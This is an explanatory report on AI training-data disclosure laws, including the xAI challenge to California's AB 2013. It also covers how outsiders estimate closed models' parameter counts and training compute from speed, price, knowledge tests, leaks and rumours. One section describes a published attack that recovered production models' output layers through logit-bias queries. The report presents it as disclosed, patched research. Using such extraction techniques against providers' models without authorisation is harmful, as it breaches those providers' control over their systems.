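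xAI's speech argument came closer to success. The company wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason for the law and to tailor it narrowly. The state usually loses under that test. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information that helps them choose between products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. That test requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. xAI argued that consumers could learn nothing useful about a model from its training data, which Bernal found hard to believe. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win the speech argument, because there was little evidence on whether the law goes too far.

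On xAI's vagueness argument, Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. "Data point" is a better example of a vague term, because a page of text can count as one data point or as several hundred tokens. That ambiguity makes companies' answers harder to compare, but it hardly makes the law impossible to obey, since "general ranges" are acceptable. CGTN's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law* (2026) reported that California's Justice Department called the ruling a "key win".

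xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its lawyers asked for strict scrutiny again, and argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law asks for high-level descriptions and that xAI had still not named a secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took the state's side. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 does not seem to burden xAI's own speech unduly.

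The choice of test could affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI would endanger SB 53 and the RAISE Act. LawAI adds that xAI wants to limit the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* doctrine, under which courts apply a lenient test when states require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product. If the doctrine covered only misleading advertisements or offers of sale, companies could use the same argument against financial disclosure rules. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten other laws less.

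Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) writes in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The case before Bernal is on hold in the meantime, and developers still have to comply with AB 2013. A win for xAI at this stage would only suspend enforcement against the company, because the appeal concerns the injunction and not the final outcome.

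### Vague summaries and trade secrets

Under the EU template for training-data summaries, companies are supposed to list the most relevant domain names their crawlers visited. OpenAI instead listed categories such as "region-specific portals" and "community and general-interest sites". The AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. A newspaper publisher can learn from OpenAI's summary that its crawler is called GPTBot and block it in future, but cannot learn whether OpenAI has already copied the newspaper's articles.

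*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Shen, Liu and other Stanford researchers (2026), traces the problem to the laws' design. It argues that lawmakers have required a general description of the data when their goals call for access to it. Someone who wants to enforce a copyright needs to know whether a particular work was in the training set. Dataset statistics and a list of source types can't show that, however honestly the company compiles them. The researchers also doubt that anyone can verify such descriptions from the model alone. A model can train on a document without reproducing it, and questioning the model won't reveal whether the people who wrote the text consented.

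In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) goes further and doubts that more detailed lists would make companies accountable. A list shows what data went in but not why, which he considers more important. For example, crawlers have to choose which pages to visit first, and research suggests that this can favour older, well-linked websites in English. Developers publish almost nothing about how these choices are made. Orr's point is fair as it applies to bias, but it carries less weight for the publisher with a copyright claim, who mainly needs to know what OpenAI copied.

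A group of AI researchers made a different case for disclosure in a brief to the Ninth Circuit. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, which may include personal or illegal material or questions from the tests used to evaluate it. That is a good reason to want disclosure, but the statements published so far would not reveal any of these things. OpenAI says its data "may include personal information", which is true of almost any large collection of web pages, and its EU summary has no list that could be searched for test questions.

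The developers' objection is stronger for some details than for others, and it is weak for the size bands. A rival learns almost nothing from knowing that Grok 4.5's training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens, and xAI published that fact itself while its case against California was under way. Narrower bands, with steps at 20, 40 and 80 trillion tokens for example, would tell outsiders much more about a model's scale without revealing what was in the data.

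The objection is stronger against a detailed list of sources and the share each contributed. Developers put much effort into choosing and mixing data, and a competitor could copy a good mixture without running the experiments behind it. xAI may be right that even an incomplete list would help competitors. But AB 2013 does not require proportions, and the court record does not show which of the law's twelve topics would force xAI to reveal anything its competitors don't already know. The answers published so far suggest that companies can stay very general without being penalized. These answers may also become the standard for smaller developers, which Goodwin expects to model their statements on OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

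Shen and colleagues describe a form of access, which they call membership access, that would suit copyright owners better and reveal less to rivals. A person submits a book, a web page or a piece of code and learns only whether it was in the training data. The developer would not have to publish its sources or the proportions in which it mixed them. A competitor could still submit thousands of documents to work out what a company had used, so the developer would need to limit queries or require proof of ownership. The same article may also appear on a dozen websites with small changes, so someone would have to decide how close a match counts. A copyright owner who was told that a work was not in the data would still have to trust the company, unless an auditor could search the data independently.

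## Estimating the size of a closed model from outside

Disclosure laws have not made the parameter count of any leading closed model public. Anyone who pays for access can still measure how fast a model responds and how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly, both of which depend partly on its size. Researchers have used these measurements to estimate model size, but two estimates for the same model can differ more than sixfold.

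### Speed and price

To generate a token, a chip has to read the weights that the model uses for that token out of memory. The speed of a reply therefore puts a ceiling on the number of weights. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common server, can read 3.35 terabytes per second each, or 26.8 together. If a model on that server produces 100 tokens a second for one user, the chips have a hundredth of a second for each token:

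26.8 TB/s ÷ 100 tokens/s = 268 GB per token

At one byte per weight, 268 GB holds 268 billion parameters, so the model can have at most that many active parameters. The calculation puts no limit on the total parameter count, because the chips don't need to read idle experts.

An outsider can measure how fast a model produces tokens but has to guess everything else. Providers store weights in different number formats, and using fewer bits per weight fits more weights into each gigabyte. Many also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model then produces several tokens each time its weights are read. The number of chips also varies. In a 2026 analysis of whether computing capacity is running short, Epoch AI assumes racks of 72 linked chips. The table shows how these choices change the upper limit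 on the size of a model that produces 100 tokens a second.

| Assumption about the provider | Ceiling on active parameters |
|---|---|
| 8 chips, two bytes per weight | 134 billion |
| 8 chips, one byte per weight | 268 billion |
| 8 chips, half a byte per weight | 536 billion |
| 8 chips, one byte, three tokens per pass | 804 billion |
| 72 newer chips at 8 TB/s each, one byte | 5.8 trillion |

The last ceiling is far too high, because chips that share a model must also exchange results at every layer, which takes time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, combines the limits on arithmetic, memory and communication between chips, and searches for the division of work that gives the fastest replies at a given cost. A companion article, Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, reports that the delay per token grows with the square root of the model's size.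 By that rule, a model that takes twice as long per token on the same hardware is four times as large.

Estimates that assume running time grows with the square root of model size also magnify timing errors. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) found that heavy load could double the measured running time at some providers. An analyst who attributed that doubling to model size would overestimate the size fourfold.

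Price depends even more on details that customers can't see. A server can batch requests, reading each weight once and applying it to tokens for many users. Suppose a server has eight chips that each cost $3 an hour, the figure Epoch AI used for Nvidia's H200. The server costs $24 an hour, and if it generates 100 tokens a second for one user, it produces 360,000 tokens an hour at $67 per million. If 50 users shared it at the same speed, the cost would fall to $1.33 per million, though in practice each user's speed would drop somewhat as the batch grew. The provider then adds a profit margin, which it doesn't publish either.

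Batching also affects whether speed reflects the active or the total parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, but different tokens need different experts. If the router chose experts evenly and independently, the server would have to read about 96% of the experts in a layer to process a batch of 100 tokens. The weights read per step match the active parameters when the server handles a single user, but approach the total when it is busy.

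Epoch AI applied this reasoning to GPT-4o in 2024. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens. Epoch AI calculated the speeds and prices at which a provider could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, depending on OpenAI's markup. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is right, GPT-4o has about 225 billion. An error in the leaked figure would change this estimate by the same proportion.

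For its 2026 analysis of computing capacity, Epoch AI calculated serving costs for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, rather than estimating the size of a closed model. It cautioned that little is known about how closed models differ from Kimi K2.6.

### Timing long prompts

Speed also depends on a model's design, as Epoch AI's latency study of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 shows. Epoch AI sent the models prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens and timed how long each took to produce its first token. Before it can do so, a model has to process the whole prompt, and at these lengths arithmetic takes up most of the time. The work done by the weights grows in proportion to the prompt. Full attention, in which every token looks back at all earlier ones, grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI therefore fitted a curve with both terms:

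time = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the prompt length in millions of tokens, and γ captures the quadratic part.

| Model | γ | Time added by 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | The same, at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 0.071 s | 0.216 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 0.136 s | 0.324 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

(The added times for the Claude models come from straight-line fits.)

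Epoch AI found a clear quadratic term in both GPT models and detected none in Sonnet 5. The Opus 5 measurements were too noisy to show whether it has one, with a 95% interval for γ from −6.3 to 9.7. Epoch AI infers that the Claude models use full attention much less than the GPT models do when processing long prompts. The prices are consistent with this, since OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens and Anthropic charges a flat rate. Epoch AI later found a quadratic term in GPT-6 Astra too.

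The study gives no parameter counts, and its results suggest that estimates derived from such timings would be wrong. Sol takes 5% longer than Sonnet 5 for each added token at 100,000 tokens and two and a half times as long at 1 million, so the apparent difference in size would depend on the length of the prompt. This is even clearer with two later OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Sol was 77% slower than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens but 13% faster at 850,000, and a change in parameter count alone could not have caused both differences.

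Comparing models from the same company looks safer. Opus 5 took about 1.7 times as long as Sonnet 5 for each added token, which would mean it has 1.7 times as many active parameters if Anthropic ran both on equal hardware with equal efficiency. But a company can give its larger model more chips to keep it responsive, in which case 1.7 would be too low an estimate of the ratio of active parameters.

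### Reading a model's width from its output scores

For a short time in 2024, outsiders could measure one dimension of some closed models almost exactly. The method used the output matrix, which in Llama 3 8B turns 4,096 internal numbers into 128,256 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Because all the scores are computed from those 4,096 numbers, they can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

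Someone who collects the full lists for 5,000 different prompts can arrange them as the columns of a matrix and calculate its rank, the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. For Llama 3 8B the rank would be 4,096, the width of the network. Rounding adds a little noise, so researchers instead compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the data varies in each independent direction, and look for the point where they drop sharply.

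Providers returned scores for only the few most likely tokens. But some also let customers raise or lower the score of any token, a feature meant for steering the output. Researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by pushing different tokens into the top few.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues described the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For under $20, they recovered the output matrices of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, apart from a transformation that the scores can't reveal. They found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's width but left it out of the paper as part of their disclosure arrangements. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096 for less than $1,000.

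OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to the first group's findings, making the attack harder. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) notes that most commercial providers don't expose the full scores that such methods need.

The measurement was precise, but a model's width does not determine its parameter count. Llama 3 8B and Mixtral-8x7B are both 4,096 wide, but have 8.03 billion and 46.7 billion parameters respectively. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most published models of the width they estimated had around 7 billion parameters, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo could have many more if it was a mixture-of-experts model.

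### Counting obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), first released in April 2026 and since revised, estimates a model's size from its factual knowledge. The number of facts a model has learned doesn't depend on the chips that run it. To recall when a small town was founded, a model has to store the year in its weights, because it can't work the year out as it could a sum. Experiments that Li cites put storage capacity at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

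The estimates depend on calibration, which means testing open-weight models of known size to see how many questions each can answer. Storage capacity alone doesn't give a useful estimate, because facts take up so little of it. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, so 1,400 such facts would fit into about 6,300 parameters.

Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 generated most of the easy ones. The hard ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists. One hard question is when the town of Eliot in York County, Maine, was founded (1810). For another type, the model is given a researcher's name and must state the person's field and one paper, colleague or institution as evidence. To sort the questions, Li gave them to six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro,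 and assigned each question to the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly. The top tier holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly.

In the revised version, Li dropped 89 flawed questions and scored 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A straight line fits the results well:

A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

A is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the tiers, and N is the total parameter count in billions. The intercept, 0.242, follows from the scores and sizes in Li's results. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to A. Solving for N gives an estimate of a closed model's size. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so log₁₀(N) is (0.826 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159, or 3.67, and N is about 4,700 billion.

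For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in knowledge-test scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Knowledge tests can therefore complement speed tests, which mainly reflect active parameters when traffic is light.

Li checked the method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of 3. Some were far off, such as about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li developed the method partly because estimates from speed and price are uncertain by at least a factor of two, but his own 90% interval is wider, extending by a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

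Small changes in the score cause large changes in the estimated size because the score goes into an exponent. In the first version of the paper, the slope was 0.147, so an increase of 0.05 in the score, equivalent to 70 of the 1,400 questions, multiplied the estimate by 10^(0.05 ÷ 0.147), or about 2.2.

A model's willingness to guess can easily affect the estimate of its size. Li's estimates for Claude Opus without its reasoning mode rise from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 1.3 trillion for 4.6, then fall to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. He doesn't think Anthropic was shrinking the model, because the later versions refuse to answer far more often and a refusal scores zero, just like a wrong answer. In an earlier example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the fifth-tier questions and its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85%.

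Li treats the figures for models that often refuse as lower bounds, so these models may be larger than even the upper ends of their intervals. GPT-4.1, by contrast, almost never refuses. Li estimates it at 2.2 trillion parameters, twice his figure for the newer GPT-5.4. Some of that gap may come from lucky guesses, since the scoring no longer penalizes wrong answers.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

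The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on social media. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers writing on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with Li's published code and data. After making two corrections, they got about 1.5 trillion.

The larger problem was in the scoring. That version gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. According to the paper, a model's score on a tier could go below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This mostly helped small models, which tend to make up an answer when they don't know the right one.

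| Scoring | Average for models under 1 billion parameters | Average for models over 500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tier scores raised to zero | about 0.05 | about 0.57 |
| Negative tier scores kept | about −0.39 | about 0.51 |

Keeping negative scores widens the score gap between the smallest and largest open-weight models from 0.52 to 0.90, so each point of score corresponds to a smaller increase in size. GPT-5.5's lead over the largest open-weight models then implies far fewer extra parameters. With this correction, a 0.05 increase in score multiplies the estimated size by 1.5, less than before, but the line fits the open-weight models less well, and the 90% interval widens from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7.

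Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. One question, about which country Cape Simpson is in, had Greenland as its only accepted answer. There are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica, so a model that correctly answered "the United States" would have been marked wrong.

The researchers concluded from the size of the change that the method was unreliable for frontier models, and they did not claim that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters. But they confirmed that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of size among open-weight models, and that total parameters matter more than active ones.

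Li acknowledged the criticism and dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier can score below zero and there is no longer a choice between the two rows of the table. He also removed the questions he had identified as ambiguous, and found that under the new scoring this changed individual frontier estimates by less than 5%.

The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Both earlier estimates fall within that interval, though the lower one is barely inside it. The first version's interval spanned a factor of 3.0 in either direction, so it would have run from about 3.2 to 29 trillion and excluded the replication's result.

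This happened because the interval, like the revised one, measures how far open-weight models scatter around the line and leaves out the effect of the scoring rules. Li reports that different penalties for wrong answers barely change how well the line fits but change the estimates two- to threefold, depending on the vendor. The calibration data therefore can't show which rule is right for a closed model. GPT-5.5 also lies beyond the range of the data. Li counts only two calibration points above 1 trillion parameters, and the largest has 1.6 trillion.

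### Famous texts and lower bounds

Nikolić took a more cautious approach by estimating minimum sizes. He gave each model short passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. Larger models memorize such texts better, and nearly every developer's training data includes them. He ran 123,000 prompts on each model with its reasoning mode off.

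Nikolić condensed the results for 19 dense open-weight models into a single index and fitted a curve from the index to the parameter count. When he left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true count, so he halves the curve's estimate to get a minimum. He gets a second minimum by comparing each closed model directly with the dense models and taking the size of the largest one it clearly beats. His lower bound is the higher of the two minimums.

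For 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, the bound never exceeded the true total. It came close once, for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters. The curve estimated 302 billion, and halving that gave a bound of 151 billion. The bounds are based on how past models behaved, so they are not mathematical limits.

The table sets them beside estimates from Li's revised paper.

| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound |
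|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
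| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion | Not tested |

The two sets of results are compatible, and for Sonnet 4.6 the lower bound would rule out the bottom part of Li's interval. But results are likely to be compatible when one method gives only a minimum and the other gives an interval that spans a factor of ten.

The lower bounds don't support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI may have stopped adding parameters and improved its models in other ways. He bases it on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all having a bound of 111 billion parameters, but Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, has the same bound. Across the mixture-of-experts models he tested, the bound ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so OpenAI could have increased the total severalfold without raising the bound. The direct comparison also can't return more than 405 billion, the size of the largest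 dense model in his set.

GPT-4o is one of the few closed models with estimates from all three approaches. Its speed and price suggested about 225 billion parameters, given the leaked size of GPT-4. Its score in Li's revised paper corresponds to about 390 billion, with an interval from 120 billion to 1.2 trillion, and Nikolić's minimum is 111 billion. A size of 200 to 400 billion would fit all three. The agreement is encouraging, although the first estimate depends on a leak and GPT-4o is more than two years old.

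Li's questions can also show whether two models are likely to be the same size, without giving the size. When two separately trained models both answer a question wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the hard questions that both got wrong, which suggests they share their weights and therefore their parameter count. The share was under 10% for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, so OpenAI may have trained them separately, at the same size or a different one. The test isn't conclusive, since GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 matched on 38% of 21 such questions despite coming from different companies. Training on similar text can presumably produce some of the same errors.

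### Estimating training compute

Training compute is a separate problem, because its main evidence comes from the developer's chips. If a model's active parameters and training tokens are public, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations with the 6ND formula. For closed models it usually has to work from hardware:

compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which can do 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilization, that gives 8.1e21 FLOP.

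The method works well only when the developer reports the chip time. Suppose OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GPUs, the lower limit it has given, for 30 to 120 days, with a peak speed of 1,000 to 2,500 trillion operations per second per GPU and the usual range of utilization. The estimate would then run from 7.8e25 to 1.3e27 FLOP, a factor of about 17. Most of that range comes from the running time and the type of chip, and very little from utilization.

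If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute and scores are both public, then finds the amount of compute that would explain a closed model's scores. But developers keep getting better results from the same compute, so an old curve would overestimate a new model's compute. When Epoch AI used this method for the leading language models of 2024, it tried to avoid this by fitting the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Llama 3. Such curves can become outdated quickly, since in Li's data, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a fixed parameter count.

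Epoch AI labels the entries in its database by confidence, and each label stands for a 90% interval. The table shows the interval each label would give for an estimate of 1e26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53.

| Label | Range either way | Interval for an estimate of 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3e25 to 3e26 |
| Likely | 10 times | 1e25 to 1e27 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2e24 to 3.1e27 |

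"Confident" covers figures a developer reported directly and estimates in which only the utilization is a guess. "Likely" applies when more details are ambiguous. "Speculative" usually means Epoch AI had to assume plausible ranges for the hardware and the training time. It gives the example of GPT-4, for which it relied on second-hand reports. The top of a "Speculative" interval can be nearly a thousand times the bottom, so a model with a central estimate of 1e26 FLOP could be below the EU's threshold of 1e25 or well above California's.

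In a 2026 table of models, Epoch AI marks GPT-5.4 "Likely" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "Unknown", apparently as confidence labels, and gives no compute figure for either. A confidence label covers the parameter count, dataset size and training compute together, and reflects the least certain recorded value.

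## What leaks, court records and memorization tests show

The second-hand reports that Epoch AI used for GPT-4 are a different kind of evidence from speed tests and quizzes. Some of what the public knows about closed models comes from people who leaked confidential information, from lawsuits that forced companies to hand over documents, and from models that repeat passages of their training text.

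### The GPT-4 leak

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Four months later, on 10 July 2023, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published details of all three in Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), which credits "many sources" but names none. The figures were behind a paywall but soon appeared on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). The poster later deleted the Twitter version, but Thompson (2023), a consultant who keeps a widely used table of model sizes, preserved a copy.

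In that copy, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, 280 billion of them active, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The leak contains enough other detail to check these numbers against each other.

| Leaked figure | Calculation from other leaked figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.8 trillion total parameters | 16 experts × 111 billion, plus 55 billion shared | 1.83 trillion |
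| About 280 billion active parameters | 2 experts × 111 billion, plus 55 billion shared | 277 billion |
| 2.15e25 FLOP | 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion | 2.18e25 |
| 2.15e25 FLOP | 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% of their peak speed | 1.9e25 to 2.4e25 |
| $63 million, at about $1 per chip-hour | 25,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 to 100 days | $54 million to $60 million |

(The A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.)

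Apart from the cost, which is slightly high, the leaked numbers fit together well. That makes careless invention unlikely, but somebody who had a few of the figures could have calculated the rest. The utilization range looks like it was calculated this way, because reaching 2.15e25 FLOP on 25,000 A100s takes 35% utilization over 90 days and 32% over 100 days, almost exactly the leaked range. If so, the hardware figures don't confirm the token count.

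The copy also overstates the number of operations needed for one token by a factor of a thousand. It gives 560 trillion, but 2 × 280 billion is 560 billion. The mistake doesn't affect the parameter counts, but it shows that whoever wrote the text did not check every line.

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1e25 FLOP, is within 4% of the 6ND result, but the two estimates probably share a source, so their agreement adds little. Epoch AI calculated its estimate from the training hardware and duration, without using parameters or tokens, and OpenAI has published neither the hardware nor the duration. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis that draws on the same database, gives GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days, which is the leak's range. A chip count of 25,000 A100s, which people attributed to a JP Morgan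 note, also circulated separately, and the leak's sources may have known that figure too.

Inflection AI, a competitor, provided a rougher check when it said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. It had reported 1e25 FLOP for the previous version. If the newer model took at least as much, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's figure. Inflection didn't explain how it knew GPT-4's compute, and it may have relied on the same rumours as others.

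GPT-4's parameter count has more support than its token count. In March 2023 the news site Semafor reported 1 trillion parameters, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's history. In June George Hotz, a hacker who founded a self-driving company, described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the programming framework PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same". In March 2024 Jensen Huang, chief executive of OpenAI's chip supplier Nvidia, told an audience that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters.

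These accounts disagree about the design. Hotz reported eight experts and SemiAnalysis sixteen, though their figures for total size were nearly the same. People who passed the rumour on may have remembered the total better than the layout, or some may have repeated each other. Huang was in a good position to know, but the leak had been public for eight months when he spoke.

Patel and Wong also argue from speed. By their calculation, eight H100 chips could not run a dense model of a trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. So if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, it must use only some of them for each token. The speed doesn't establish that GPT-4 is that large, because a dense model of 280 billion parameters would have run about as fast.

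It is fairly likely, then, that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with between one and two trillion parameters. The leak is the only source for the figure of 13 trillion training tokens. That figure counts two passes over ordinary text and four over code, so the number of unique tokens would be between 3.25 trillion (if it was all code) and 6.5 trillion (if it was all ordinary text).

The copied text is less reliable on sources. It lists two web collections, Common Crawl and RefinedWeb, at 5 trillion tokens each, and the writer guesses that the rest was pirated books, scientific papers and all of GitHub. The writer's "own opinion" is that OpenAI had a hand-collected set of college textbooks. The writer bases this on GPT-4's apparent command of many subjects and its close knowledge of some books, and recalls that it could give the identification numbers of exercises on Project Euler, a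 website of mathematical puzzles. Such knowledge could show that OpenAI trained on particular books or web pages, but not that it had a textbook collection.

### How guesses become facts

Many people meet these figures in tables that list published and rumoured sizes together. Thompson's page on GPT-4 shows how errors get in. Its summary gives 1.76 trillion parameters, but the footnote quotes Semafor's figure of 1 trillion. The next line describes the model as about 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, which matches 1 trillion parameters, whereas 1.76 trillion would make it ten times the size. Somebody evidently updated the main figure without changing the footnote or the comparison. Thompson also summarises the leak as "15x 120B parameter experts", although it describes 16 experts of 111 billion parameters each. The 15 seems to come from the number of groups of chips that held the model.

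A medical paper by Microsoft researchers made several rumoured model sizes look more credible. Published in December 2024, it listed sizes for the models the researchers had tested, including 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 8 billion for GPT-4o mini and roughly 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, passed the list on as "previously unknown model sizes". The GPT-4 figure exactly matches Hotz's rumour of 8 × 220 billion, and Microsoft had no obvious way of knowing the size of Anthropic's model. Readers could still easily take the list for inside information, because Microsoft is OpenAI's partner.

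Exploding Topics, a website about trends, then cited the Microsoft paper for its figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, alongside an estimate from the Times of India. Epoch AI had reached the same number by scaling down from GPT-4, which it said without qualification had 1.8 trillion parameters. A reader who looks up GPT-4o's size can therefore find three or four sources for 200 billion, but none got the number from OpenAI, and at least one relies on the GPT-4 leak.

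A claim from the spring of 2026 is that Claude Opus has 5 trillion parameters. Two outsiders published figures close to that in April, and Anthropic published none. Thompson (2026) gives about 5 trillion as his own estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and calls it a "match" with the 5.3 trillion from the first version of Li's factual-knowledge test. Li has since cut his estimate to 1.6 trillion, with an interval that ends at 5.1 trillion, which removes most of the support for the higher figure. Thompson grades an estimate more highly when independent signals agree on it, but a June update of his page still compared his estimate with Li's original 5.3 trillion.

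The other claim, that Grok 4.20 has half a trillion parameters, comes from xAI itself. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) reports that a 0.5-trillion-parameter model was handling Grok's traffic on X in June. It refers to the model by its internal name, "v8-small", rather than as Grok 4.20. The article draws on posts by Elon Musk, who runs xAI. In one, he describes Grok 4.5 as based on "our 1.5T V9 foundation model", which fits the "1.5T-scale" family in xAI's later model card.

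Musk can know the sizes of xAI's models, whereas Thompson can't know Claude's. Musk also has a reason to mention them, since a small model that performs well is good advertising. In November 2025 he said Grok-3 and Grok-4 have 3 trillion parameters and the planned Grok-5 would have 6 trillion. If all his statements are right, xAI's models shrank from 3 trillion parameters to 0.5 trillion and then grew to 1.5 trillion, so a later version number does not imply a larger model.

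Thompson presents Musk's 3 trillion as proof of his method, because he had estimated 3 trillion for both Grok-3 and Grok-4 months earlier. The match counts in his favour, but only as one success, because he had assumed that Grok-4 was further training of Grok-3 and so the second estimate followed from the first. His method also draws on rumours and private conversations with laboratories, which makes it hard to tell whether he calculated a figure or heard it.

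He italicizes the estimates in his table, and an estimate of 2 trillion means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. But anyone who copies only the number loses both the italics and the range. Without the italics, a reader can't tell that the 33 trillion training tokens listed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro were reported by DeepSeek, while the 30 trillion listed for gpt-oss-120b is his estimate, because OpenAI said only "trillions".

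### Court records

Copyright cases have produced the best evidence about where several developers got the books in their training data. Courts can order a company to hand over documents it would never have published, and its employees testify under oath.

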